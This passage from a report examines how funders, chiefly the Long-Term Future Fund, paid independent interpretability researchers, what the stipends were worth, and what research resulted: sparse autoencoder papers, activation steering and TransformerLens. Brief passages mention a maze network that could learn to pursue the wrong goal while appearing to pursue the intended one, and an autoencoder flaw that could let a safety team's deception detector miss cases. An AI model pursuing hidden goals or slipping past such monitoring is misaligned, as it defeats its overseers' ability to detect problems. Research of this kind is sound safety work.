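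Chughtai's grant is one of four from June to September 2023 not included in the earlier count of 38. The others are $50,000 for Jay Bailey to work on Bloom's project, $40,000 for Ross Nordby and $5,004 for Cindy Wu. Adding all four brings the total to 42 grants and about $2.20 million.

### A higher bar for interpretability

Sometime between spring 2023 and its 2024 report, the LTFF decided to judge mechanistic interpretability more strictly than other subjects. Zhang and colleagues do not give a new threshold. The main reason they give for the change is that other organisations were now funding the field and hiring for it, largely because of recent advances, some by LTFF grantees. The fund also wanted to encourage other kinds of technical safety research. Zhang called the change mild or moderate and said that many of the managers would still encourage people to work on interpretability.

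The reasoning is similar to Larsen's in Bloom's case. If somebody else would have paid a researcher anyway, money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) achieves less than it would in a field that others neglect. But new jobs only help people who can get one, and most other funding did not come in small amounts. Even in a well-funded field, a person who needs $40,000 for six months can have very few places to apply. In a fundraising post from late 2024, the LTFF wrote that most major funders made no grants below the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that for much technical safety research it was the most obvious place to apply and sometimes the only one. The fund was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress the gap.

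The LTFF did continue to make such grants. Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations* records $60,000 for Javier Ferrando Monsonís and Oscar Balcells Obeso in July 2024. (Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.)

The Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalised applications suggest that it became stricter. In August 2023, it described a fictional $120,000 interpretability project that it would have funded even with only $1 million to spend over six months. In a later set, the applications at or just below the bar for funding included a part-time project to replace the neurons of a sparse autoencoder with readable Python programs. The applicant had published at major conferences, had built interpretability tools and wanted only $6,000 for weekend work. This is weak evidence, because the projects differ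 and the details are invented.

The LTFF was also giving fewer grants to people just starting a career change, partly because courses and mentorship programmes had taken over some of that training. It preferred people in mid-career and people who could already do useful research, and its main example of the second group was MATS scholars. More than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund.

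### Funding for individuals in 2026

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million funding technical researchers. It listed 21 research areas, marked some as favourites, and advised applicants to avoid areas with a high bar (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Applicants could start with a 300-word expression of interest.

Open Philanthropy welcomed interpretability research, but with conditions. It was especially eager to fund practical uses of methods that examine a model's internals, because these had rarely outperformed methods that look only at inputs and outputs. It also wanted new ways of finding features that relied less on sparse autoencoders. Applications closed on 15 April 2025. The list ranks topics rather than types of applicant, so it does not show how much of the money went to people without an employer. According to the LTFF's fundraising post, Open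 Philanthropy's typical AI safety grant was in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or the low millions, though a commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy also had a programme of early-career and transition grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has more money to give, with $14–28 million in its main 2026 round, but it is a poor fit for someone working alone. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* requires applicants to be a charity, have a charity as their sponsor, or be an incorporated company. A round takes six to eight months, although most organisations that win a speculation grant receive it within a month of approval.

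The LTFF announced on 11 August 2026 that it is closing. Its successor launched the same day, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Caleb Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders now make grants for technical research and career changes, and that the LTFF's managers had projects they thought more valuable. The fund had chosen them because they mostly did other work in the field. Grants to individuals were also among those that created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund, and Parikh had begun to limit which grants he would consider.

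About $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund accepts applications from individuals and expects most grants to be below $150,000. But it is mainly looking for founders, because EA Funds argues that the field has many ways to train people and too few organisations.

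Independent researchers can also seek funding from Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started and which the LTFF is using to distribute much of its remaining money. It uses the S-Process, accepts individuals and expects to give out $15–25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Its funders include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Habryka and Parikh are taking part in the first round. One reader of the closing announcement warned that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who allocate the money.

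## Could a researcher live on a grant?

Most recipients could live on a grant while it lasted, and a few lived well, but nobody could count on getting another. In mid-2023 the median LTFF interpretability grant was $40,000. If that covered six months of research and a two-month wait for the next grant, a single person in the United States would have had about $3,600 a month left for rent, food and everything else.

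### How the LTFF set a stipend

Oliver Habryka's rule of thumb for the size of a grant was "industry stipend minus 30%". He explains in his part of the report by Bergal and colleagues that he wanted applicants to be able to work out a reasonable request without much negotiation. He also wanted the sum to be high enough to keep talented people from going into industry, but low enough to deter anyone who saw a grant as easy money with little supervision.

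An appendix by Caleb Parikh describes the usual procedure. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to live and work, and took about 70% of that. If the applicant's request was close to this figure, the fund paid the requested amount. If it was far off, the manager considered changing it, based on factors such as the applicant's track record. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount. The 70% rule was mainly for new applicants who hadn't yet proved themselves. The managers sometimes disagreed about pay.

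Funders were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. An applicant who didn't know what others were getting could therefore end up with a small stipend by asking for too little.

Habryka also thought that self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, because they have to pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. The procedure in Parikh's appendix doesn't include this addition. For someone who could earn $100,000 in industry, the 70% rule gives a stipend of $70,000. The addition would raise it to $84,000–$98,000. Without it, the $70,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $50,000–$58,000, by Habryka's estimate.

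Academic pay was an imperfect guide for setting LTFF stipends, even though much of this work resembled what doctoral students and postdocs do. Universities can pay less partly because they also offer prestige and a chance of a permanent post, whereas the LTFF could offer only money.

### From $1,000 to $18,000 a month

The sums varied enormously, even after adjusting for the length of the grant.

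| Recipient | Grant | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iván Godoy | $6,000 | 6 | $1,000 |
| Anonymous mathematician | $5,300 | 3 | $1,767 |
| Hoagy Cunningham (first grant) | $20,000 | 6 | $3,333 |
| Joshua Reiners | $16,300 | 4 | $4,075 |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 |
| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | 6 | $8,333 |
| Nathaniel Monson | $70,000 | 6 | $11,667 |
| Alexander Turner (year-long stipend) | $220,000 | 12 | $18,333 |

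Godoy's grant was for alignment theory, but it is included because it was one of the smallest full-time stipends the LTFF gave anyone. He planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, where pay and rents were much lower than in California, so the 70% rule would have produced a low figure. Part-time grants, such as Aidan Ewart's $7,700, could also be small.

Location can't fully explain the difference in stipends. Monson received $70,000 to learn interpretability from a curriculum, three and a half times what Cunningham received for the same number of months of research. Monson may have had a better-paid alternative or just asked for more. Either would have raised his stipend under the LTFF's procedure, though neither has much to do with the value of the research.

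Turner's stipend was much higher than the others. If the fund set it at 70% of what he could have earned in industry, it assumed an industry salary of about $314,000. If the stipend also included Habryka's addition for the self-employed, the assumed salary was between $224,000 and $262,000.

The LTFF hadn't yet paid this stipend when its report came out, but it almost certainly paid at least part of it later. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Year-long stipend for research into shard theory and mechanistic interpretability* lists the $220,000 as a grant the same grantmakers made under the LTFF, and credits it with one paper so far. A funder is unlikely to credit a paper to a grant it never paid. The entry doesn't give a payment date or confirm that Turner drew the full amount. It also dates the award to 1 January 2023, while the LTFF's own list has April.

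The AI Risk Mitigation Fund concedes that the stipend was "on the higher side" but defends it by citing Turner's earning potential in the private sector and the quality of his earlier research.

### A budget for $40,000

Suppose a single person with no children receives a $40,000 grant for six months of research in 2023. They live in Texas, which has no state income tax, and have no other income that year. The IRS treats the grant as self-employment income. Their next grant arrives two months after the six months end, so the money has to last eight months.

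| Item | Assumption | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Six months of research | $40,000 |
| Computing | $100 a month for six months | −$600 |
| Health insurance | $400 a month for eight months, with no subsidy | −$3,200 |
| Self-employment tax | 15.3% of 92.35% of the grant, after computing costs | −$5,567 |
| Federal income tax | 2023 rates, after the $13,850 standard deduction and deductions for insurance and half the self-employment tax | −$2,128 |
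| Left to live on | Eight months | $28,505 |

That leaves about $3,560 a month. If the next grant had arrived on time, this person would have had about $4,870 a month, so the two-month gap costs them roughly as much as both taxes combined.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. Many people with this income could get an insurance subsidy, and a deduction for small businesses could cut the income tax by a few hundred dollars. If the grant counted as ordinary income rather than self-employment earnings, the tax bill would fall by nearly $4,800. But the budget leaves out a pension, debts and a desk outside the home, and a project that trained many sparse autoencoders could cost much more than $100 a month in computing. In California, where much of the field works, state tax would take only a few hundred dollars more, but rent could easily take more than half of what was left.

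Grantees in other countries sometimes paid no tax. In *Grantees*, an EA Forum discussion of how people organise their finances, one LTFF grantee assumed the grant would be tax-free because academic stipends had been tax-free in Australia, Sweden and Brazil. The grantee asked a tax lawyer to check.

Even without a gap between grants, a grant is worth less than a salary of the same size. Two consecutive $40,000 grants provide $80,000 a year, which on the same assumptions leaves about $55,600 to live on. An American employee with employer-paid insurance would take home that amount from a salary of roughly $68,000, so the grantee needs about 18% more, close to the bottom of Habryka's range. With a two-month gap after every grant, the grantee's yearly income falls to $60,000, equivalent to a salary of about $50,000.

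Smith's stipend didn't keep up with prices. He got $40,000 for six months in January 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding* lists the same sum under his name for six months in the third quarter of 2024. By then, American consumer prices had risen by about 12%.

### Living from one grant to the next

A grantee could not count on avoiding a two-month gap by applying well before the money ran out. The LTFF's median reply time was 29 days, but some applicants waited for months during the shortage of 2023. Applying early also meant asking for more money before there was much to show for the last grant.

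*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months of LTFF funding, which the researcher spent trying out several areas of alignment research. After one month they knew they wanted to continue, and they applied to Lightspeed. Lightspeed turned them down, which left them with no income until they could find another grant. They signed up to deliver pizzas so that they could pay the rent, and hoped to win prize money in a machine-learning competition.

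Researchers with a better record still had to keep applying. Joseph Bloom's first LTFF stipend covered six months from February 2023. *Regranting in 2026* records that Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave him $25,000 through Manifund that July, which paid for six more months at half the LTFF's monthly rate. If Lightspeed's $52,000 grant for trajectory models was also his, one of the LTFF's most successful interpretability grantees asked three funders for money within a year.

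*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* reports that its author, who worked on the theory of agency, spent about a day on each grant application and usually had a decision in about a month. Someone with no published work would probably need longer to apply.

Looking for money can also take up much of a researcher's time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) describes losing a job when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, closed its team for theoretical research on agents. The institute's decision process, and later grant applications and job hunting, had used up much of the research time in the first half of that year. More than a month after the job ended, abramdemski had no funding and had opened a page for small monthly donations, but did not expect it to become the main source of income. Jobs at safety organisations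 weren't completely secure either, although they normally lasted longer than six months.

The person who started the discussion in *Grantees* asked whether short grants were an option at all for someone mid-career who wanted a stable home and a family. One reply was that a grantee is basically a freelancer and can follow existing advice for freelancers. The comparison is sensible but limited, because a freelancer usually has several clients, while an interpretability researcher in 2023 had only a few possible funders, some of whom shared donors.

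### Working alone

Many people still wanted to be independent. The researcher who tried it for two months called it "truly living the dream", because they could work every day on whatever seemed most interesting or important. They found it easier than expected to start contributing, and could often make significant progress on an open problem within a few weeks. They also had time to help other people with their projects, and ended by encouraging readers to try two months of it.

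The theorist of agency was just as enthusiastic. They expected to make about $90,000 that year, set their own agenda, published most of their work directly online, and dealt with almost no university bureaucracy. They also warned that independence "means self-employment, and everything that goes with it". A job could easily have been a step backwards for someone with a clear research programme and enough experience to pursue it.

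These accounts are biased, since people who enjoyed independent research are more likely to write posts recommending it. But the researcher who ran the trial also described the difficulties. Nobody told them what to work on, whether they had done enough for the day or whether they were going in the right direction, and they had to decide for themselves when to give up on a project. They described the guilt that can come with a day off and the worry about wasting donors' money. Writing code and running experiments took less time than they had expected, but deciding what to do next and writing up the results, the two things a supervisor helps with most, took much longer.

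Having other people around helped a good deal. The author worked at home for the first month, then got a desk in a local office for people in effective altruism. Colleagues there made them take breaks, listened when they were stuck and gave quick feedback. Some grantees used grant money to work near other people. Turner's $30,000 for shared office space came to $6,000 a month, nearly as much as Smith's whole stipend. The LTFF also paid Jay Bailey to work on Bloom's project, so Bloom did not always work alone.

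Independent researchers also had more difficulty knowing what others were working on. In a progress report on Manifund, an interpretability grantee who is almost certainly Bloom wrote that four months of work had gone more slowly than expected and might be partly redundant. He gave several reasons for the slow progress, so it shouldn't all be blamed on working alone. But outsiders are more likely to duplicate research, because laboratories work on many projects for months before publishing them. During the same four months, he switched from trajectory models to sparse autoencoders, which he considered a significant advance. He didn't have to persuade a manager, while an employee might have had to finish the original project first.

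Independent researchers also couldn't do interpretability work on the largest models, because it requires access to a model's parameters and activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their best models. A bigger grant wouldn't have solved this, since paying customers get a model's outputs but not its activations. Researchers could still study basic questions in small public models, but they couldn't directly check whether the answers also held for the systems that worried the funders most.

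Immigration rules were another obstacle. A grantee had no employer to sponsor a work visa, so anyone who wanted to move to Berkeley or London to be near others in the field had to find another legal route. Those who stayed in their home country avoided this problem, and a grant in dollars could cover more months of living expenses if that country was cheaper.

### What laboratories and universities paid

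Parikh wrote in the appendix that some LTFF grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI lab. That is five times Smith's yearly rate and nearly twice Turner's. He gave no examples, and a lab salary was an option only for people who could get an offer.

For a newcomer, a doctorate was often a more realistic comparison. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid doctoral students $37,000 a year in 2023. Smith's $80,000 was more than double that, and Reiners's rate of about $49,000 a year was also higher. The anonymous mathematician's rate, about $21,000 a year, was lower.

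A doctoral student also has a supervisor and several years of reasonably secure funding, and usually pays no tuition. But few professors worked on mechanistic interpretability in 2022, and admission takes most of a year, whereas a grantee could start almost immediately. Some people, such as Zach Furman, used grants to prepare for a doctorate.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's Fellows Program, whose first cohort began in March 2025, offers something between a grant and a job. It started as a pilot for 10–15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Fellows were to work full-time with Anthropic's researchers for six months without becoming employees, and each was expected to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The grantees of 2022–2024 did not have this option when they applied to the LTFF.

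The fellowship now lasts four months and pays much better than most LTFF stipends did. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada, plus benefits that vary by country. The American rate comes to about $67,000 over four months. Over 26 weeks, the length of Smith's grants, it would be about $100,000, two and a half times what he received. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

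Fellows also get a mentor, a shared workspace in Berkeley or London, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, the computing money adds up to about $60,000, which is more than the entire median LTFF or Lightspeed interpretability grant. According to the job description, fellows will mainly use outside resources, such as open-source models and the access that companies sell to the public, so they won't necessarily get to look inside Anthropic's own models.

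Anthropic says that by autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part in the program, and more than 65% of them had published work from their fellowship. More than 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Interpretability fellows had released a method for tracing some of the steps a language model takes to produce an output, and outside researchers can use it on supported models.

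Anthropic gave higher percentages in the job description for the May and July cohorts, writing that more than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and more than 40% had received full-time offers. The two sets of figures measure different things, because a fellow can write a paper that isn't published yet or turn down a job offer. The newest fellows had also had less time to publish. The program may still have become less successful as it grew, but these figures can't establish that. All four figures are Anthropic's own, cover every research area in the program, and appear on pages meant to attract applicants.

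Anthropic now pays some other temporary researchers even more. Its Anthropic Residency, for professors, founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research, pays the equivalent of $350,000–$500,000 a year for placements of six weeks to six months. Anthropic also advertises a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role for experts in subjects such as philosophy and law, which pays $100,000–$167,000 for four months. Neither is aimed at the beginners whom the LTFF often funded.

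Fellows give up much of the freedom that the independent researchers valued. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it, so the research has to match the company's priorities. The LTFF, by contrast, was willing to pay Turner for a year of research in a direction that the evaluator of his grant disliked.

The program also excludes people whom the LTFF could support. Fellows must live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the program, so Godoy could not have taken part from his home in Buenos Aires. They must also already have the right to work in the country where they live, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. It does sponsor visas for many full-time employees, so a foreign researcher may find it easier to move for a permanent job than for the fellowship that could lead to one.

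## What research did the grants pay for?

The best-known result is a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose three lead authors all received money from the LTFF. Other grants paid for research on steering language models, a study of a maze-solving network, and maintenance of TransformerLens, the software library that Neel Nanda started. At least six of the 23 named interpretability grants that the LTFF listed for May 2023 to March 2024 led to a public paper or tool. The true number is almost certainly much higher, because the fund reported results for only a few of its grants.

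### The money behind the sparse autoencoder paper

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Smith (who publishes as Logan Riggs) contributed equally to the paper, and Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey were the other authors. Cunningham's first LTFF grant, $20,000 in October 2022, was for his project on hidden messages. In 2023 all three lead authors received interpretability grants: $35,300 for Cunningham, $40,000 for Smith and $7,700 for Ewart.

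Zhang and colleagues date all three grants to October 2023, a month after the manuscript came out, and give slightly higher sums for Cunningham ($35,923) and Ewart ($7,929). Cunningham's grant was partly for drafting a paper, so he presumably applied before the manuscript was ready. But most of this money must have paid for work done afterwards.

In the manuscript's acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues say that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported Smith, Open Philanthropy supported Huben, and the MATS programme helped Cunningham. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenAI gave credits for the models that scored the features.

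The three grants from 2023 total about $84,000. Adding Cunningham's first grant and all of Smith's stipends over two years brings the total to about $224,000, though some of that money went to other projects. Cunningham and colleagues also built on an earlier report by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, which these LTFF grants didn't fund.

### What Cunningham and colleagues found

The SAE in this paper calculates the strength of each feature as c = ReLU(Mx + b), where x is the model's activity and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. It then rebuilds the activity as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training sets M and b, and each row of M is one feature. The researchers fixed the length of each row because training could otherwise have lowered the sparsity penalty just by making the rows longer.

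They applied this mainly to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. In the smaller of their two models, the residual stream is a list of 512 numbers, and the SAEs in the main comparison represented it using 1,024 features. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

The team checked whether the features meant anything by using an automated test that OpenAI researchers had developed. GPT-4 read five snippets of text on which a feature was very active and described the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on ten other snippets, half of them chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity.

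The team compared SAE features with four alternatives, using 150 features for each method: the individual numbers in the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). SAE features scored much better in the early layers, but by layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The researchers suggested that features in late layers might be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 never saw.

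Another experiment tested whether the features influenced what the larger model wrote. In a typical example, Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, who must be Bob. The researchers ran the model on the same story with Vanessa in Bob's place and saved the strengths of the features. They then copied some of those strengths into the original run and measured how close the predictions came to those for Vanessa's story. Getting equally close took fewer and smaller changes with SAE features than with PCA. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

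The features still missed a lot. When the team replaced the activity in one layer of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next piece of text, and a value of 25 is like choosing between 25 equally likely options.) The method also worked poorly on the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons, because many of the features there never became active.

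### Anthropic's paper a few weeks later

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. They used almost the same method on a much simpler model, with far more data, and checked their results in more ways.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two public models with many layers | One-layer model that the team trained |
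| Activity studied | Mainly the residual stream | The 512 neurons of the MLP layer |
| Data for training one SAE | 5–50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Number of features | 1,024 in the main comparison | 4,096 in the main analysis, up to 131,072 in others |
| Who judged the features | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | One of the authors, and Claude |
| Cost of using the reconstruction | Perplexity rose from 25 to 40 | 21% of the MLP layer's benefit lost |

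The last row doesn't show which SAE was more accurate, because the two SAEs reconstructed different parts of the model. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so any error there affects all the later layers. Anthropic's SAE reconstructed an MLP layer, and information could also travel around that layer, so a poor reconstruction did less damage.

Anthropic's evidence about what the features meant was much stronger. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

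The team also examined a few features in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active, and 98% of the text on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The researchers then trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a nearly identical feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

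Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the features reflected patterns in the text rather than what the model had learned. They randomly shuffled the model's parameters and trained an SAE on the result. Many of this SAE's features responded to a single word, and the team could make little sense of the others. Cunningham and colleagues had compared their features with random directions, but not with the features of a random network.

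Anthropic's team had also dealt with the inactive features by regularly checking for features that had stopped responding and resetting them to match examples that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they planned to do something similar.

### A dispute in the LTFF's own report

Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the passage on Smith's grant, had the impression that SAE research by both the independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability in 2023, though he admitted he wasn't an expert. A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw an earlier draft strongly disagreed. According to Zhang and colleagues, this person thought Anthropic's paper had enough evidence to be worth extending, while the independent research was "not dispositive". Zhang found this plausible but wasn't fully convinced.

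The report doesn't name the critic. When a reader asked about a conflict of interest, the reply was that the critic didn't work at Anthropic. Zhang had an interest of his own, since his fund had paid for some of the research he praised.

The critic was right that Anthropic had the better evidence. The independent paper showed an advantage that faded in the later layers, and the automated test used to measure it gave low scores even to many of the successful features. A researcher who had read only that paper in September 2023 could reasonably have waited for more proof before working on SAEs for a year.

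But the independent paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, studied SAEs in multilayer models, which Anthropic's did not. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic worried that their findings from a one-layer model might not carry over to larger ones, and wrote that other people's success with SAEs in multilayer models gave them more confidence. It's impossible to know whether the independent paper would have persuaded others by itself, because Anthropic's came out so soon afterwards.

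Anthropic published its research later, as Zhang said, but Bricken and colleagues had been trying several approaches to the problem since their earlier paper on superposition, so they didn't simply copy the independent team. Both groups drew on the report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge.

Together, the two papers are good evidence that SAEs can find directions that are easier to describe than single neurons, and that at least some of these directions affect what a model writes. Neither paper came close to fully explaining a model or tested whether SAEs could detect a dangerous one.

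### How researchers regard sparse autoencoders now

SAEs became a large research area, and the independent paper is one of its standard references. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it for 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, jointly credits the papers by Cunningham and Bricken with establishing that the method gives useful features in models of this kind.

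They are more cautious about SAEs than researchers were during the excitement of 2023. They warn that a feature can have a sensible description, or be useful for changing a model's behaviour, without being part of how the model normally works. They recommend that someone who already knows what to look for, such as whether a text is positive or negative, start with an ordinary classifier trained on the model's activity. SAEs are more attractive when a researcher wants a list of features to explore without knowing in advance what to look for.

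In a study that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, Heap and colleagues found that, in several settings, SAEs trained on random networks got overall interpretability scores similar to those trained on real ones. Automated scores like the ones in the independent paper can therefore be high even when the network has learned nothing. This supports the critic's view that the paper needed more evidence, but it doesn't prove that Cunningham's features were meaningless, and the experiment with Alice and Bob didn't depend on the scores.

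Joseph Bloom, another LTFF grantee, co-authored research on a different problem, called absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". The "short" feature may come to represent the initial S as well, so that the general feature stays off when "short" appears. Someone watching the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected the S. A safety team that relied on a feature for deception could miss some cases for the same reason.

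Researchers are still working on SAEs. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents them as a scalable way to break down a model's activity, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tries to fix some of their weaknesses.

### Activation addition and the maze

Alexander Turner's team worked on changing a model's behaviour by editing its activity directly. Their method, activation addition, needs no extra training. To make a model write more positively, a researcher might run it on the word "love" and then on the word "hate", and record its activity at the same layer each time. The difference between the two recordings is a steering vector. The researcher multiplies it by a number c and adds it to that layer's input while the model processes a new prompt:

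h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the model's normal activity, and h₊ and h₋ are the two recordings. A larger c steers the model more strongly. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports that the method works best in the middle layers. The team tested it on toxicity and sentiment and checked whether the model kept its general abilities.

The maze project used a much smaller network, with 3.5 million parameters, that other researchers had trained. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and was trained with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In the version that Turner's team mainly studied, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines what such a network has learned to pursue and whether people can redirect it by changing its internal activity.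 This matters for safety because a network trained this way could learn to head for the top right corner while appearing to look for cheese.

The LTFF's $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid paid for outside writers to help turn the team's posts on the forum LessWrong into two academic papers, so that senior researchers wouldn't have to spend much time on the writing. The posts already described the main results of both projects, so the grant didn't pay for the original discoveries. Both papers appeared as preprints, but Zhang believed that no conference or journal had published either one by the time of his report.

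Zhang also wrote that better control over language models could do harm by making them more profitable and speeding up the development of more capable ones. He guessed that the fund had made the right decision, but said its managers often found such cases difficult.

Other researchers soon built on the method. A follow-up paper on steering the model Llama 2, co-authored by Turner, appeared at a leading conference on language processing in August 2024. *Angular Steering* (2025) cites both papers, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites the original paper and several newer variants.

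A method closely related to activation addition has outperformed SAEs in a direct comparison. It uses the difference between the average activity on two sets of examples, rather than on a single pair of prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. The difference in averages scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

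### Looking after TransformerLens

Bryce Meyer received $50,000 in 2023 to build and improve open-source interpretability tools. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026) records another $90,000 in April 2024 to cover a year of maintenance and some large changes to the code.

Fixing the library's bugs and adapting it to new models is useful work, but an academic career rarely rewards it because other people write the papers that use the library. At $7,500 a month, Meyer's second grant cost slightly more than Smith's stipend. A single improvement to the library could save time for everyone who uses it, so the grant may have been very good value. Its effect is hard to measure, because a count of papers by LTFF grantees would not include the research that Meyer made easier.

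### How many grants led to something public?

The grants that Zhang and colleagues list for May 2023 to March 2024 allow a rough estimate of how many had a public output. Of those with a named recipient, 23 count as interpretability grants under the rule used for the funding totals, and together they come to $912,499. A grant counts as having a public output if the fund's report, its grant records or the papers on SAEs and steering connect it to a paper, post or tool.

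| Result | Grants | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 5 | $153,852 |
| Tool | 1 | $50,000 |
| No output found | 17 | $708,647 |

Five grants are linked to papers. Cunningham, Smith and Ewart each received one, Thiergart and MacDiarmid shared one, and the fifth provided $30,000 for the running costs of Turner's team. A tool, TransformerLens, is also linked to a grant. Together, these account for 26% of the grants and 22% of the money.

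A stricter count would include only three grants, because Smith and Ewart received theirs after the SAE manuscript was out, and Turner's team received its money after its first paper on steering.

However, 26% is a minimum, and the other 17 grants were not necessarily failures. Zhang described the results of only a few grants. Five of the 23 dated from 2024 and had barely started when the period ended. Many independent researchers published their findings as blog posts, which are easy to miss and may not name the funder. A search under each recipient's name would almost certainly find more.

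Some of the 17 also had aims that a count of papers doesn't measure. Nathaniel Monson's $70,000 was for study, although he hoped to solve one of Nanda's open problems. Brian Tan received $61,460 to try out a training programme in Manila. Even if a project produced nothing public, someone could have learned enough from it to get a job, or found that the field didn't suit them.

The anonymous grants are impossible to check. One of them, a $275,000 grant in March 2024 for an interpretability research platform, was larger than all six successful grants in the table combined.

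The sample also leaves out people who came to interpretability after their grant. Bart Bussmann received $9,057 in June 2023 to try out alignment research for two months, and promised to write about the experience. He is almost certainly the researcher who signed up to deliver pizzas after Lightspeed turned him down. In 2024 he was the first author of a paper on BatchTopK, an improved SAE that can use more features for some pieces of text than for others. A year later he published another new SAE design with Noa Nabeshima, who was probably the recipient of Lightspeed's $88,900 "Nabeshima Interpretability Study".

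## How many recipients joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another laboratory?

Some recipients probably joined a laboratory, but the LTFF and Lightspeed never published a number, and their grant records don't include recipients' later jobs. According to the records, at least nine of 29 named interpretability recipients got more than one grant. Without employment records for the 29, there is no reliable hiring rate for any laboratory, and a recipient may well work at one even if the grant lists don't mention it.

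### The LTFF's claim about Anthropic

The only claim on record comes from Linchuan Zhang's notes on Logan Smith's stipend. Zhang believes that Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, and that they continued their interpretability work there. He doesn't say who they were or how many.

Zhang was well placed to hear such news because he had joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the LTFF. But he hedged the claim with "I believe", and it covers only one company and one research topic. He also warned that the grants he chose to describe were probably unrepresentative of the fund's average grant. If "some" means two people, they would be only 7% of the 29 recipients, though two would be a large share of a group as small as the SAE paper's three lead authors.

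### Who belongs in the count

The 29 are the lead recipients of interpretability grants from January 2022 to September 2023 whose names, or at least surnames, are public. Nineteen received LTFF grants counted in the original funding total, and seven received grants from Lightspeed. The other three are Jay Bailey, Ross Nordby and Cindy Wu, whose LTFF grants became known later.

Sam Marks's LTFF grant doesn't meet the rule for including people. He received $26,000 in January 2023 for three people to spend three weeks reviewing alignment research agendas. Callum McDougall's LTFF grant is a borderline case. He shared $125,000 with Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin in May 2022 to investigate the origins of modularity in neural networks.

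Counting McDougall or Marks on the basis of a later interpretability job would inflate the hiring rate, because it would mean choosing people by their later success. A rule broad enough to include McDougall would also have to include Bushnaq and Griffin, as well as David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi, who shared $26,342 for work on modularity. Including Marks would mean counting dozens of people with general alignment grants.

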